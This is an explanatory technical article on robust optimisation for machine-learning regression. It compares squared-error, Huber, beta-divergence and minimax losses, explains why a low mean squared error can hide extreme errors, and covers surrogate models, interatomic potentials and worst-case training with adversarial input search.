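# Robust optimisation for machine-learning regression: accepting a higher average error to prevent extreme errors

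## Regression, measures of error and two meanings of "robust"

A regression model predicts a number from a set of inputs. It might predict the strength of a batch of concrete from its recipe and age, or the energy of a group of atoms from their positions. Engineers and scientists usually train such models to minimise the average squared error. A model with a small average error can still be badly wrong on a few inputs, and in some uses a few large errors do more harm than many small ones. In regression, robust optimisation is a family of methods that accept a somewhat higher average error in exchange for smaller extreme errors. The name can be confusing because statisticians were already using "robust" for something close to the opposite.

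### Errors, losses and training

If y is the true value and f(x) is the model's prediction on input x, the residual is r = y − f(x) and the error is its size, |r|. A loss function turns each residual into a penalty, called the loss. Training adjusts the model's parameters (the slope and intercept of a line, or the many weights of a neural network) to minimise the average loss over the training data. The standard procedure for neural networks is gradient descent, which repeatedly computes how the average loss changes with each parameter and moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it.

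A low average loss on the training data is useful only if the model also works on other data. Practitioners therefore hold back some examples as test data and measure the errors on them. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons why a good training result may not carry over. With too few examples, a model may overfit, which means that it fits accidents of the sample. The conditions of use may differ from those that produced the training data (distribution shift). The training data may also contain outliers and measurement errors (contamination).

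Several measures boil a set of errors down to one number:

- The mean absolute error is the average of |r|.
- The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of r². Its square root, the RMSE, has the same units as the prediction.
- An error quantile is the size that a stated share of the errors do not exceed. If the 95% quantile is 3, then 95% of the errors are 3 or smaller. The largest few per cent of the errors form the tail.
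- The maximum error is the largest |r|, either over a dataset or over every input in a stated domain. Anyone can read the maximum over a dataset off a list. The maximum over a domain includes inputs that nobody has tested.

### Five values and one constant

Suppose the true values are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, and the model predicts the same constant c every time. There are three natural choices for c.

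| Constant | Mean absolute error | MSE | RMSE | 80% error quantile | Maximum error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (median) | 2 | 20 | 4.5 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 (mean) | 3.2 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 (midpoint) | 5 | 25 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The median has the lowest mean absolute error, the mean has the lowest MSE, and the midpoint has the lowest maximum error. This is true for any set of numbers, not only these five. *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* (Berzal, 2025) derives the general result for the mean and the median. The expected squared error of a prediction c has the derivative 2c − 2E[Y], where E[Y] is the mean outcome, and this is zero when c equals the mean. The expected absolute error has the derivative P(Y ≤ c) − P(Y > c), which is zero at the median. The maximum error is lowest when c is halfway between the smallest and largest values, because moving c towards either one increases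 its distance from the other.

So a network trained on MSE estimates the average outcome at each input. Berzal also shows that minimising MSE gives the most likely model if the noise is Gaussian, while minimising absolute error does so if the noise follows a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails. Very large deviations are very rare under Gaussian noise, so the case for squared error is weaker when they do occur.

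The five values also show how much the MSE rises as the maximum error falls. Their MSE is 16 + (c − 2)², and their maximum error is 10 − c for any c between 0 and 5. Moving c from 2 to 3 raises the MSE from 16 to 17 and cuts the maximum error from 8 to 7. Moving c from 3 to 5 raises the MSE by another 8, to 25, and cuts the maximum error by 2, to 5. The first reduction in maximum error adds little to the MSE because the MSE is nearly flat around its minimum.

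We can write c as a weighted average in which the 10 has weight w and the zeros share the rest, so c = 10w. The mean weights all five values equally, which gives w = 0.2. The median corresponds to w = 0 and the midpoint to w = 0.5. Robust statistics gives an unusual value less weight than the mean does, while robust optimisation gives it more.

### Robust statistics: less influence for outlying data

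Blanchet and colleagues trace the term "robustness" to the statistician George Box, who in 1953 used it for procedures that are insensitive to departures from ideal assumptions. The usual concern is bad data. In the model that Peter Huber proposed in 1964, a share 1 − ε of the data comes from the distribution of interest and a share ε comes from an unknown source. The mean is sensitive to such contamination. If the 10 is changed to 10,000, the mean rises from 2 to 2,000 and the midpoint rises to 5,000, while the median stays at 0. Statisticians measure this sensitivity with the breakdown point, the smallest share of corrupted data that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. For the mean of n values it is 1/n, because a single corrupted value can do this.

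Huber's remedy was a loss that is quadratic for small residuals and linear for large ones:

h(r) = r²/2 if |r| ≤ δ, and δ|r| − δ²/2 if |r| > δ.

The derivative of the loss measures how hard a data point pulls on the fit. With squared error, the pull grows with the residual without limit, while with the Huber loss it stops growing once it reaches δ. In the five-value example, each of the four zeros pulls c down with strength c and the 10 pulls it up with strength δ, so the pulls balance at c = δ/4. The best constant is 0.25 at δ = 1 and rises to the mean, 2, at δ = 8. As δ shrinks to zero, the best constant approaches the median.

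The Huber loss limits the influence of each outlier, but the combined influence of many outliers on the same side can still be large. Noel, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Alternate loss functions and regression models that achieve robustness to outliers*, fitted a line to 1,000 points scattered around y = 2x + 3, together with 500 outliers clustered far below it. With squared error, the slope was off by 53.4% and the intercept by 204.3%. With the Huber loss, these errors fell to 23.3% and 93.5%, which is much better but still not a usable fit.

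Ghosh and Jana (2026), in *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences*, use a training loss that reduces the pull of very large residuals towards zero. A β-divergence measures the distance between two distributions, with a parameter β that controls how much unlikely data points count. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, training with a β-divergence multiplies the pull of each residual r by exp(−βr²/(2σ²)). As a residual grows, its pull therefore rises at first and then falls towards zero. Setting β = 0 recovers ordinary MSE training. Since σ determines which residuals count as large, the method alternates between updating the network with σ fixed and re-estimating σ with the network fixed.

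On the five values, with σ held at 1 and β = 0.5, the 10 gets a weight of about e⁻²⁵, and the best constant is 0 to ten decimal places. But the loss has another, shallower minimum near 10, where the four zeros are the outliers. Ghosh and Jana prove that their procedure converges to stationary points, which need not be the global minimum.

They also prove that, for large samples, the breakdown point is 50% for every β above 0 and up to 1, compared with 0 for MSE training. This guarantee is strong but narrow, because it rules out predictions that grow without limit along with the outliers but doesn't establish how accurate the model is when the outliers are merely large. Their simulations partly address that question. In one, they trained networks on 800 points from a rapidly oscillating curve with noise of standard deviation 0.1, after shifting a share of the training values upwards by about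 2. The table gives the average MSE on clean test data over 1,000 simulated datasets.

| Training loss | No corruption | 10% corrupted | 30% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.0126 | 0.0702 | 0.4102 |
| Absolute error | 0.0137 | 0.0148 | 0.0256 |
| Huber | 0.0131 | 0.0149 | 0.0667 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.0127 | 0.0132 | 0.3148 |
| β = 0.3 | 0.0131 | 0.0133 | 0.0140 |
| β = 1 | 0.0164 | 0.0162 | 0.0159 |

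With 30% corruption, β = 0.1 does almost as badly as squared error, even though the 50% guarantee also covers this level of corruption. A larger β fixes this but raises test error on clean data, by about 4% at β = 0.3 and 30% at β = 1. Choosing β well therefore requires some idea of how corrupted the data are.

Ghosh and Jana also report gains on real data. For predicting the strength of concrete, β = 0.5 lowered the trimmed MSE from 14.0 to 10.9. This measure leaves out the largest 20% of the squared errors before averaging, which is reasonable if those cases are faulty records. If they are genuine, the measure omits the errors that robust optimisation is meant to reduce, and the worst ones could have grown without affecting it.

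### Robust optimisation: more influence for hard cases

Robust optimisation instead addresses the risk that a model may meet harsher conditions than average, even if the data are good. It considers the maximum error each model could make across a set of possibilities, then chooses the model with the smallest maximum error. If the possibilities are the five values, the answer is 5, midway between the smallest and largest.

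Blanchet and colleagues explain the difference by timing. In robust statistics, the data were corrupted before the model was fitted, and the statistician tries to undo the corruption. The statistician can therefore be optimistic and look for the model and the plausible correction of the data that together give the lowest loss. Distributionally robust optimisation, the branch that guards against changes in the distribution of the data, deals with a change that comes after the model is fitted. It assumes the worst case because nobody can correct that change in advance.

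Okuno (2024), in *An integrated perspective of robustness in regression*, works out the same contrast for regression and calls the two approaches "roughly converse strategies". The optimistic approach includes the Huber loss, which results when the statistician may move any recorded value by an amount m and picks the m that minimises (r + m)²/2 + δ|m|, where r is the original residual. If the residual is no larger than δ, any move adds more to the penalty δ|m| than it takes off the squared-error term, so the value stays put and the loss is r²/2. If the residual is larger, the best move reduces its size to δ, and the total is δ²/2 + δ(|r| − δ), which equals δ|r| − δ²/2. Using the Huber loss therefore amounts to using squared error while assuming that part of every large residual is a recording fault.

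In the pessimistic approach, an imagined opponent shifts the model's inputs, within a budget ρ, to make the squared error as large as possible. For a linear model with coefficients θ, Okuno cites a proof that this replaces each error |r| with |r| + ρ‖θ‖ before squaring, where ‖θ‖ measures the size of the coefficients. This penalises large coefficients, so the fit shrinks them.

Pessimism and optimism affect accuracy through bias and variance. If a model were trained many times, each time on a fresh dataset, bias would be the gap between the truth and its average prediction, and variance would be the scatter of its predictions around that average. The expected squared error on new data is the noise plus the squared bias plus the variance. Shrunken coefficients vary less from one dataset to the next but are systematically too small, so pessimism lowers variance and raises bias. Optimism tends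 to do the reverse.

Okuno tested this on linear models with three inputs, using 50 data points and 100 repetitions. A single parameter moved the method from pessimism through ordinary least squares to optimism. The trade-off appeared both when noise was added to the inputs and when 5% of the outcomes were increased by 10, but it had exceptions that matter in practice. When the outcomes contained outliers, a little optimism also cut the variance sharply. When the true relationship was curved but the model was a straight line, optimism could make both bias and variance worse, while pessimism still lowered the variance almost every time. With 250 clean points and a correct model, least squares was already best. Okuno recommends a small amount of pessimism whether or not the model is correct, which seems sensible for linear models of this size, but the experiments included no neural networks.

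The variance result does not extend to every kind of robust optimisation. Okuno's opponent perturbs the inputs, and a constant prediction ignores its inputs, so the answer for the five values would stay at 2. Minimising the maximum error moves it to 5. This does not make the estimate more stable, because protecting against the largest error can mean relying heavily on a few data points. If five values are repeatedly drawn at random, with replacement, from the original five, the mean of the draws has a variance of 3.2. The midpoint has a variance of about 5.5, because it depends almost entirely on whether the 10 is drawn.

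### Whether the 10 is real

That reliance is justified only if those data points are correct. If the 10 is an error and should be 0, every true value is 0. The median is then exactly right, the mean is off by 2 everywhere, and the midpoint is off by 5 everywhere, with no extreme value to protect against. If the 10 is genuine, perhaps a rare load on a bridge, the median misses it by 10, while the midpoint is never off by more than 5.

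The five numbers are the same in both cases, so no loss function can tell the cases apart. That requires outside evidence, such as a repeated measurement, the instrument's log, or a physical reason why 10 is or is not possible. A wrong guess means either that a Huber or β-divergence loss produces a model that largely ignores a genuine hazard, or that training on the worst errors pulls the model towards a mislabelled point.

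Real datasets can also contain both kinds of odd value. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) addresses both problems together. In its setting, data from the true source are contaminated before training, and the distribution shifts further between training and use. Anyone fitting a single model in this setting has to discount some odd values and give extra weight to others.

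## Why a model with a low mean squared error can still be wildly wrong

A model trained to minimise the mean squared error (MSE) can still make enormous errors, because the MSE is an average. An error's contribution to it is its squared size multiplied by its frequency, so an enormous error adds very little if it is rare enough. This is true even though squaring penalises large errors heavily. Doubling an error quadruples its penalty, so one error of 10 adds as much to the MSE as a hundred errors of 1.

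### Squared size times frequency

Suppose a model makes a million predictions, all exact except one that is off by 1,000. The squared error of that prediction is a million, so the MSE over all the predictions is 1, and so is the RMSE. A model that is off by exactly 1 every time has the same MSE and RMSE. If the application can tolerate errors of up to 5, only the second model is safe on every prediction.

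The MSE does limit how often large errors occur. Every case with an error of at least t contributes at least t² to the sum of squares, and every other case contributes at least zero. The MSE is therefore at least t² times the share of cases with errors of t or more. Dividing by t² gives a version of Chebyshev's inequality:

P(|error| ≥ t) ≤ MSE/t².

With an RMSE of 1, at most 1% of errors can reach 10, and at most one in a million can reach 1,000. The example above reaches the second limit, so the MSE alone cannot give a tighter bound. Over N cases, the maximum error can be as large as √N times the RMSE. Over a continuous domain, the maximum error has no limit, because a spike in the error can have any height if it is narrow enough.

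The measured MSE can be even lower than this. If one input in a million produces the error of 1,000, a random test set of 10,000 inputs has a 99% chance of containing no such input, in which case the measured MSE is zero.

### Where the extreme errors come from

One cause is that the training data are sparse in some regions. Yin and Li (2025), in *Learning Task-Specific Predictive Models for Scientific Computing*, give the example of a molecule with two stable states. A simulation at low temperature spends nearly all its time near those states, so the data contain few examples of the transition between them. Suppose the transition makes up 0.1% of the data. An error of 3 there adds only 0.009 to the MSE, about as much as an error of 0.095 everywhere else. Collecting more data in the same way leaves the transition's share of the data unchanged. A training objective that gives the transition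 points more weight can help, as long as the data include some and their values are correct.

Changing the objective does much less to reduce errors outside the range of the data. For example, when a straight line is fitted to the curve y = x² using training data spread evenly between x = 0 and x = 1, the line with the lowest MSE is y = x − 1/6. Its RMSE is 0.07 and its maximum error within the range is 0.17, but at x = 3 it predicts 2.83 when the true value is 9. The line with the lowest maximum error within the range is y = x − 1/8, which cuts that maximum to 0.125 but is still off by 6.1 at x = 3. Preventing such an error requires data near x = 3, knowledge of the curve's shape, or a rule against using the model there.

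Extreme errors can also occur on well-covered inputs if the model has too little capacity to represent a function that fits every case. Minimising the MSE then uses the available capacity to fit the common cases. The extreme example is a model that can only predict a constant. If the 10 in the five-value example stood among 999 zeros instead of four, the constant with the lowest MSE would be 0.01, with an RMSE of 0.32 and a maximum error of 9.99. A different objective can still reduce the maximum error, but it raises the RMSE much more than with five values. Moving to the midpoint roughly halves the maximum error and raises the RMSE from 0.32 to 5.

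Too little training can cause a similar problem. *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning* (2026) follows a network as it learns a dominant pattern that has some exceptions. The error on the exceptions fell at first, then rose several-fold as the network applied the dominant pattern to them, and finally fell again. The error on regular examples kept falling while the error on the exceptions rose, so the MSE can fall while the maximum error rises.

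Some targets have two likely values for the same input. Suppose drivers approaching a tree steer 30° to the left half the time and 30° to the right the other half. A model that minimises mean squared error predicts the mean, 0°, which steers the car straight into the tree. Minimising the maximum error does not help, because the midpoint is also 0°. The problem is that the model outputs a single number. It could instead predict a distribution with two peaks, or use an extra input that tells the two cases apart.

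Measurements contain noise that no model can predict. *Physics-constrained neural search for model discrimination and complexity reduction in seed imbibition* (2026) used small neural networks to model 192 weighings of seeds taking up water. Even a model that predicted the exact mean would have a test error of about 0.131 g, the scatter of a single weighing. The networks reached 0.142 g, so a perfect model would have reduced the error by only about 8%. Noise can also produce large residuals. If it is Gaussian, the largest of a million residuals is typically about five standard deviations, even with a perfect model. No training objective can remove this part of the error, and one that concentrates on the largest residuals may fit the noise.

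### How use makes rare errors common

The bound on large errors holds only if inputs occur with the same frequencies in use as in the data used to measure the MSE. This assumption fails when another program chooses the inputs. For example, engineers often train a surrogate model, a fast learned approximation of a slow calculation or simulation, and then use an optimiser to search for the design with the best predicted performance.

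If the million predictions above are scores for candidate designs, and the one error is an overestimate of 1,000, the optimiser will select the overestimated design unless the true scores differ by about that much. A single error in a million predictions then determines the result. An underestimate of 1,000 might make the optimiser miss a good design, but it would not give a bad one the highest score.

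The same thing happens with ordinary errors. If all N candidates are equally good, the one with the highest score is the one with the largest error in its favour. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the average overestimate for Gaussian errors as σ·m(N), where σ is the standard deviation of the errors and m(N) is the expected maximum of N standard normal variables. This is about 1.5σ for 10 candidates, 3.2σ for 1,000 and 4.9σ for a million. Real differences in quality between the candidates reduce the overestimate. If they account for a share λ of the variance in the scores, it is multiplied by √(1 − λ). Economists call this effect the winner's curse, and *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) credits Smith and Winkler (2006) with the name "optimizer's curse" for its counterpart in management decisions.

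The formula assumes that errors are equally large everywhere. They are usually larger where data are sparse, so an optimiser can find more favourable errors there. In *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) review methods for finding good designs from a fixed dataset and treat optimisers' exploitation of model errors in unseen regions as a central difficulty. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) disputes the assumption that a surrogate with a low enough MSE will lead to good designs. It identifies the mismatch between the training data and near-optimal designs as the main source of error.

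Standard checks may not reveal the problem. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which the model is accurate and calibrated, the historical data are randomised, and fitting and evaluation use separate data. The choice with the best predicted outcome still has no real benefit, because the model overestimates it in a region where data are sparse. One precaution is to restrict the search. In *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025), the optimiser cannot choose a wing shape that is too far from its 20 nearest neighbours in the training data.

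### The largest error on the inputs a procedure visits

Many procedures, including optimisation, evaluate a surrogate repeatedly and use each output to choose the next input. Yin and Li prove that the error in such a procedure's final result is at most a constant times the surrogate's maximum error on the inputs visited, provided that the true function and every step of the procedure are Lipschitz continuous. A function is Lipschitz continuous if changing its input changes its output by at most a fixed multiple of the input change.

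The argument is easiest to follow for a simulation that moves a point forward in small steps. At each step, the procedure evaluates the surrogate at the current point and moves by τ times the answer. Let E be the surrogate's maximum error on the points visited, and let C be the Lipschitz constant of the true function. The gap between the simulated path and the true path can grow in two ways during one step. The surrogate's own error adds at most τE. The simulated point is also in a slightly wrong place, where the true function has a different value, and this multiplies the existing gap by at most 1 + τC. Adding these contributions over k steps gives

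gap ≤ E × ((1 + τC)ᵏ − 1)/C.

With C = 1 and τ = 0.01, the gap is at most 1.7E after 100 steps, but the limit grows to about 21,000E after 1,000 steps. The bound is useful for short calculations but very loose for long ones. Because it is only an upper limit, a large error on a visited input may not spoil the result.

Yin and Li use a simple example to show that the surrogate with the lowest MSE can still produce a badly wrong simulation. The true function, which gives the rate of change of x, is −α|x| for x between −1 and 1, and the surrogate has to be a straight line. The flat line at −α/2 has the lowest MSE. Starting from x = 1, the true path decays towards zero and never crosses it, while the simulated path falls at a constant speed. With ατ = 0.1, where τ is the time step, the true path is at 0.015 after 40 steps and the simulated path is at −1.

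The line −αx gives exactly the right path because it matches the true function for all positive x. Over the whole range, its MSE is eight times that of the flat line, and its maximum error is four times as large (2α instead of α/2). Minimising the maximum error over the whole range would therefore also have picked the flat line. The relevant maximum is over the inputs that the procedure visits.

Nobody knows before training which inputs a task will require, so Yin and Li first train a model on MSE and use it to carry out the task. They then give more weight to training points near the inputs visited, especially where the estimated error is large, and repeat the process. They tested the method on predicting a chaotic system, controlling a pendulum on a cart, and finding a minimum-energy path between two stable states, using 100,000 training points and 20 random seeds. It reduced the error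 in the final result in most cases. The gains were largest for small models and for training data that differed most from the inputs the task required. In the chaotic system, giving more weight to large errors without regard to the task brought no improvement. All the training values were exact, so the experiments did not test how noise affects the method.

### Evidence from interatomic potentials

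Interatomic potentials are among the most closely studied surrogates. *A practical guide to machine learning interatomic potentials* (Jacobs, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) defines one as a function that takes the positions and elements of a group of atoms and returns their energy. Most potentials also return the forces on the atoms, which follow from how the energy changes with position. The usual reference for these values is density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical calculation that is accurate but slow. According to the guide, learned potentials typically have energy errors of a few to tens of thousandths of an electronvolt per atom, often a tenth of the error of older physics-based formulas.

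*FP-DeErr* (Amirian, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) compared the forces from eleven general-purpose potentials with DFT forces on MatPES, a dataset of atomic structures both near equilibrium and far from it. For each atom, it measured the error in the strength of the force, in electronvolts per ångström (eV/Å). The table shows five of the potentials. The last column is calculated from the paper's published figures.

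| Potential | Mean absolute error | RMSE | Atoms with error below 0.01 | Atoms with error above 1 | Share of MSE from errors above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3GNet | 0.44 | 1.49 | 4.6% | 10.79% | 95% |
| MACE | 0.23 | 1.93 | 8.3% | 3.44% | 98% |
| UMA | 0.56 | 7.93 | 15.1% | 2.69% | 99.9% |
| DPA4 | 0.15 | 2.16 | 19.7% | 1.64% | 99% |
| MACE-MatPES | 0.08 | 1.10 | 19.0% | 0.25% | 99% |

Nearly all of the MSE comes from a small minority of atoms. The most striking case is UMA, which has more than three times as many highly accurate forces as M3GNet and only a quarter as many errors above 1 eV/Å, yet its RMSE is five times as high. UMA has more errors than M3GNet above 4 eV/Å. Without the atoms whose errors exceed 1 eV/Å, UMA's mean absolute error falls from 0.56 to 0.12. All eleven potentials had some errors above 10 eV/Å, and *Risk-Controlled DFT Selection for Machine-Learned Interatomic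 Potentials* (Ryu, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports an error of 2.5 × 10⁷ eV/Å on another dataset.

These errors probably have more than one cause. UMA is by far the largest of the eleven models, and its extreme errors disappear on a test set from OMat24, one of its training sources. This suggests that unfamiliar inputs cause them, and a new objective on the same training data may not fix that. MACE-MatPES was trained on the data in the table, but 0.25% of its predicted forces are still off by more than 1 eV/Å. A different objective is more likely to reduce those errors, since the examples are already in the training set.

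Many easy cases can mask such errors, which Amirian and colleagues call the "dilution effect". They count an atom as far from equilibrium if the true force on it is above 1 eV/Å. These atoms make up 26.8% of MatPES but only 6.1% of MPtrj, an older dataset. CHGNet, another of the eleven potentials, has a mean absolute error of 0.70 on these atoms and 0.31 overall. If the mix of atoms matched MPtrj and CHGNet's error within each group stayed the same, its overall error would drop to about 0.20 without any improvement in the model.

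Average errors were also a poor guide to performance on practical tasks. One test used the potentials to identify the most stable combination of structure and composition in each of 22 families of materials. M3GNet, GRACE and MACE had almost the same average energy error, at 49, 52 and 53 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom, but they were right for 22.7%, 45.5% and 40.9% of the families respectively. In another test, on 154 routes an ion can take through a solid, 3–10% of the completed calculations gave an energy profile without the expected hill. Some uses are less sensitive to such errors. In preliminary simulations of lithium diffusion, several potentials gave activation energies comparable to the reference despite their errors on individual routes.

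*Worse Forces Can Lead to Better Structures* (Dramko, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a potential can become less accurate at predicting forces but more accurate at finding stable structures. The study concerns relaxation, in which a program repeatedly moves atoms along the predicted forces until they settle into a stable structure. Starting from trained potentials, Dramko and colleagues ran the whole relaxation, measured the distance between the final structure and the DFT one, giving heavier atoms more weight, and adjusted the potential by gradient descent through every step to reduce that distance. For defects in silicon, the average force error tripled, from 4.32 to 13.36, while the average structural error fell from 5.25 to 2.73. Most of their nine combinations of model and dataset showed the same trade-off. They warn against using the altered forces to simulate how atoms move over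 time.

In one combination, fine-tuning a network called PaiNN on pure crystals raised the average structural error on the training set from 216 to about 50 million across four runs with different random seeds. Almost all of the increase came from one of the 16,382 relaxations in a single run, which had an error of 3.261 × 10¹². Without the worst 5% of cases in each run, the average fell from 166.8 to 165.9, so a trimmed measure like the one Ghosh and Jana used for concrete would have shown a slight improvement.

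The test results showed little sign of this. The average structural error on the test set rose by only 2%, from 119.9 to 122.5. But the test set contained just 96 crystals, and a failure that occurs once in 16,382 cases has about a 0.6% chance of appearing in a set that small.

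## Minimising the largest error

The most direct way to prevent extreme errors is to train on the maximum error itself. Given N examples, minimax regression chooses the parameters θ that minimise

max |yₖ − f(xₖ; θ)| over k = 1, …, N.

For the five values and a constant prediction, minimising the largest error gave the midpoint. The method is also called Chebyshev regression, although it predates Pafnuty Chebyshev. Laplace used the criterion in 1786, according to Watson's *Approximation in normed linear spaces* (2000). Chebyshev began to study its counterpart for continuous functions in the 1850s, after analysing a linkage in steam engines.

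### Linear models

A linear model predicts β·x, a weighted sum of the inputs. Finding the weights with the lowest maximum error is a linear program, which means minimising a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities. The trick is to add a variable t for the largest error:

minimise t, subject to −t ≤ yₖ − β·xₖ ≤ t for every k.

Each example contributes two inequalities, so N examples and n weights give 2N inequalities in n + 1 unknowns. Standard solvers can find the exact optimum.

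At the optimum, several errors of opposite sign tie for the largest. For example, the line y = x − 1/8 has the lowest maximum error of any line on the curve y = x² between 0 and 1. Its residual is +1/8 at x = 0, −1/8 at x = 1/2 and +1/8 at x = 1. A line with a lower maximum error would have to be above this one at x = 0, below it at x = 1/2 and above it again at x = 1. But the gap between two straight lines changes at a constant rate, so it can't change sign twice, and no better line exists.

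Three points were enough to rule out any improvement for a line, which has two coefficients. For a linear model with n coefficients, n + 1 points are enough. Watson cites a result that Charles de la Vallée Poussin proved in 1911. For each subset of n + 1 data points, there is a lowest maximum error that the model can achieve. The largest of these values is the lowest maximum error it can achieve on the whole dataset. So if a model has 10 coefficients and a million training examples, 11 examples determine how low the maximum error can go. One wrong value among those 11 can shift the whole fit, but small changes to the other examples make no difference as long as their errors stay below the maximum.

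Whether this is a weakness depends on the noise. *Non-asymptotic bounds for the ℓ∞ estimator in linear regression with uniform noise* (Yi and Neykov, 2021) studies noise that is equally likely to take any value between −a and a. If a is unknown, minimax regression gives the most likely model, and the error in its coefficients shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples, compared with 1/√n for least squares. The error shrinks faster because the noise cannot exceed a in size. An example whose noise is very close to that limit narrowly limits which coefficients are possible, and a larger dataset contains more such examples.

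The difference is easy to calculate when the model is a constant. With 100 measurements and noise spread evenly between −1 and 1, the midpoint of the smallest and largest measurements has a standard deviation of 0.014, compared with 0.058 for the mean. With 10,000 measurements, the figures are 0.00014 and 0.0058. With Gaussian noise, which is unbounded, the mean is more precise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, going from 100 to 10,000 measurements cuts the standard deviation of the mean from 0.1 to 0.01, but that of the midpoint only from about 0.3 to 0.2. With Laplace noise, the midpoint does not converge. Yi and Neykov also warn that minimax regression may do badly, or fail to converge on the truth, when the noise is unbounded.

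Minimax regression is best suited to data with little or no noise. The training data for surrogate models often meets this condition because it comes from a calculation that always gives the same output for the same input.

### A smooth version of the maximum

A neural network's predictions are not linear in its parameters, so a linear program can't find the parameters that minimise the largest error. Gradient descent on the maximum error is also awkward, because the gradient at each step depends only on the example with the largest error, and reducing that error can make a different example the worst one.

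Bemporad (2026), in *Worst-case Nonlinear Regression with Error Bounds*, replaces the maximum with a smooth function called log-sum-exp:

S = (1/γ) log Σₖ (exp(γrₖ) + exp(−γrₖ)),

where rₖ is the residual on example k and γ is a positive number chosen in advance. Each example appears twice, once with each sign, so that large positive and large negative residuals both count.

It is possible to work out how far S can be from the true maximum, E. The sum has 2N terms. None is larger than exp(γE), and at least one is equal to it. The sum is therefore between exp(γE) and 2N exp(γE). Taking logarithms and dividing by γ gives

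E ≤ S ≤ E + log(2N)/γ.

With N = 1,000 and γ = 100, the gap is at most 0.076. As γ grows, the gap shrinks to zero and minimising S becomes the same problem as minimising E.

The choice of γ also determines how strongly training concentrates on the worst cases. Suppose two examples have errors of 0.50 and 0.45. At γ = 100, the example with the smaller error has less than 1% as much influence on the fit as the other, compared with 61% at γ = 10. Tilted losses use a similar exponential weighting.

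If γ is too small for the scale of the errors, the method behaves like ordinary training. When γr is much less than 1, exp(γr) + exp(−γr) is approximately 2 + γ²r², and S is approximately log(2N)/γ + (γ/2) × MSE. The first term is constant, so minimising S amounts to minimising the MSE. A suitable γ therefore depends on the target's units and how small the errors are expected to become. Bemporad's default is γ = 10.

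### Searching for the worst input

Even a perfect minimax fit controls the error only on the training examples. Bemporad's method extends this control to a whole domain, such as every combination of inputs within stated ranges, by repeatedly looking for the input where the model does worst:

1. Choose some initial inputs, for example at random, and compute the true function at each of them.
2. Train the network by minimising S on these examples.
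3. Search the whole domain for the input where the network's error is largest.
4. Add that input and its true value to the training data.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the largest error is below a chosen threshold or the computing budget runs out.

The largest error can go up from one round to the next, so the method keeps the model with the smallest one.

The parabola gives a small example, with a straight line in place of the network. The training set starts with only the points at x = 0 and x = 1/2. The line y = x/2 passes through both, so its error on the training data is zero. A search between 0 and 1 finds an error of 0.5 at x = 1. With that point added, the minimax line is y = x − 1/8. Another search finds no error above 1/8, which is already the largest error on the three training points, so the line is optimal.

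Evgeny Remes published this loop for linear models in the 1930s. Each round fits the model to a few points with the lowest possible maximum error, then searches the whole domain for the model's actual maximum error. No model of the same form can have a lower maximum error on the whole domain than the fit achieves on those few points, so the difference between the two errors is the most that the maximum error could still fall. The loop ends when they are equal. For neural networks, the fit does not provide this lower limit, because training may stop at a poor local minimum. A high maximum error could then mean either that the network is too small or that training went badly.

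As the loop adds extreme cases, the network may start to fit them better and all other cases worse. Errors below the maximum hardly affect S when γ is large, so the loss does little to keep typical errors small. Bemporad therefore allows the MSE, multiplied by a small weight, to be added to the objective. The weight was 0.0001 in the largest experiment.

### The bound and its conditions

The last search gives a bound on the error at every input in the domain. The bound holds even if training was unsuccessful, because the search measures the error of whatever network training produced, but it depends on two other conditions.

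One requirement is access to the true function at any input the search chooses. A simulator or an equation solver can provide this, but a fixed table of measurements can't. The search may need thousands of calls to the simulator or solver.

The search must also find the true maximum error, or come provably close. Bemporad shows that it will eventually come within any tolerance δ > 0 of the maximum if the true function and the network are both Lipschitz continuous. Let K be the sum of their Lipschitz constants. The error then changes by at most Kd when the input moves a distance d. The search algorithm, DIRECT, keeps dividing the domain into smaller boxes, so it eventually evaluates a point within δ/K of the worst input. The error at that point is within δ of the maximum.

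The number of evaluations needed can be very large. To guarantee a tolerance of 0.01 with K = 10, some evaluated point must be within 0.001 of the worst input. That input's location is unknown, so a guarantee based only on K requires an evaluated point that close to every point in the domain. An even grid would need about 500,000 points on a unit square and about a trillion on the equivalent four-dimensional domain. Bemporad's tests allowed at most 2,000 evaluations per search. DIRECT concentrates its evaluations on promising regions, so it may well have found the true maxima, but the theorem doesn't guarantee the published bounds. Formal verification of networks is another way to seek such a guarantee.

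A single bound for the whole domain is also larger than necessary wherever the model is accurate. Bemporad refines it by training a second network to output an envelope, a positive function of the input that is at least as large as the error on every training example. Another global search finds the largest ratio of error to envelope in the domain, and multiplying the envelope by this ratio makes it a valid bound everywhere. The final bound at each input is the smaller of the scaled envelope and the constant bound. Its upper and lower limits can also differ, for uses in which overestimates and underestimates have different consequences.

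### Results on small control problems

The most informative experiment is about model predictive control, in which a controller chooses each action by solving an optimisation problem over the next several time steps. Solving it repeatedly can be too slow, so engineers train a network to predict the solution. Bemporad's network had four inputs describing the state of the system, the target and the previous action. The table compares three ways of training it, with each maximum error taken over the whole domain.

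| Training data | Loss | Maximum error | MSE | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 random inputs | MSE | 0.399 | 0.00062 | 70 s |
| 100,000 random inputs | Smoothed maximum | 0.398 | 0.00053 | 79 s |
| 1,000 initial inputs and 1,000 found by search | Smoothed maximum plus a small MSE term | 0.065 | 0.00029 | 2,233 s |

The search reduced the maximum error to a sixth with a fiftieth of the data, but took about 30 times as long. The controller may change its action by at most 0.5 per step, and the maximum error fell from 80% of that limit to 13%. An engineer can treat an error of this size as a disturbance and check that the control system tolerates it.

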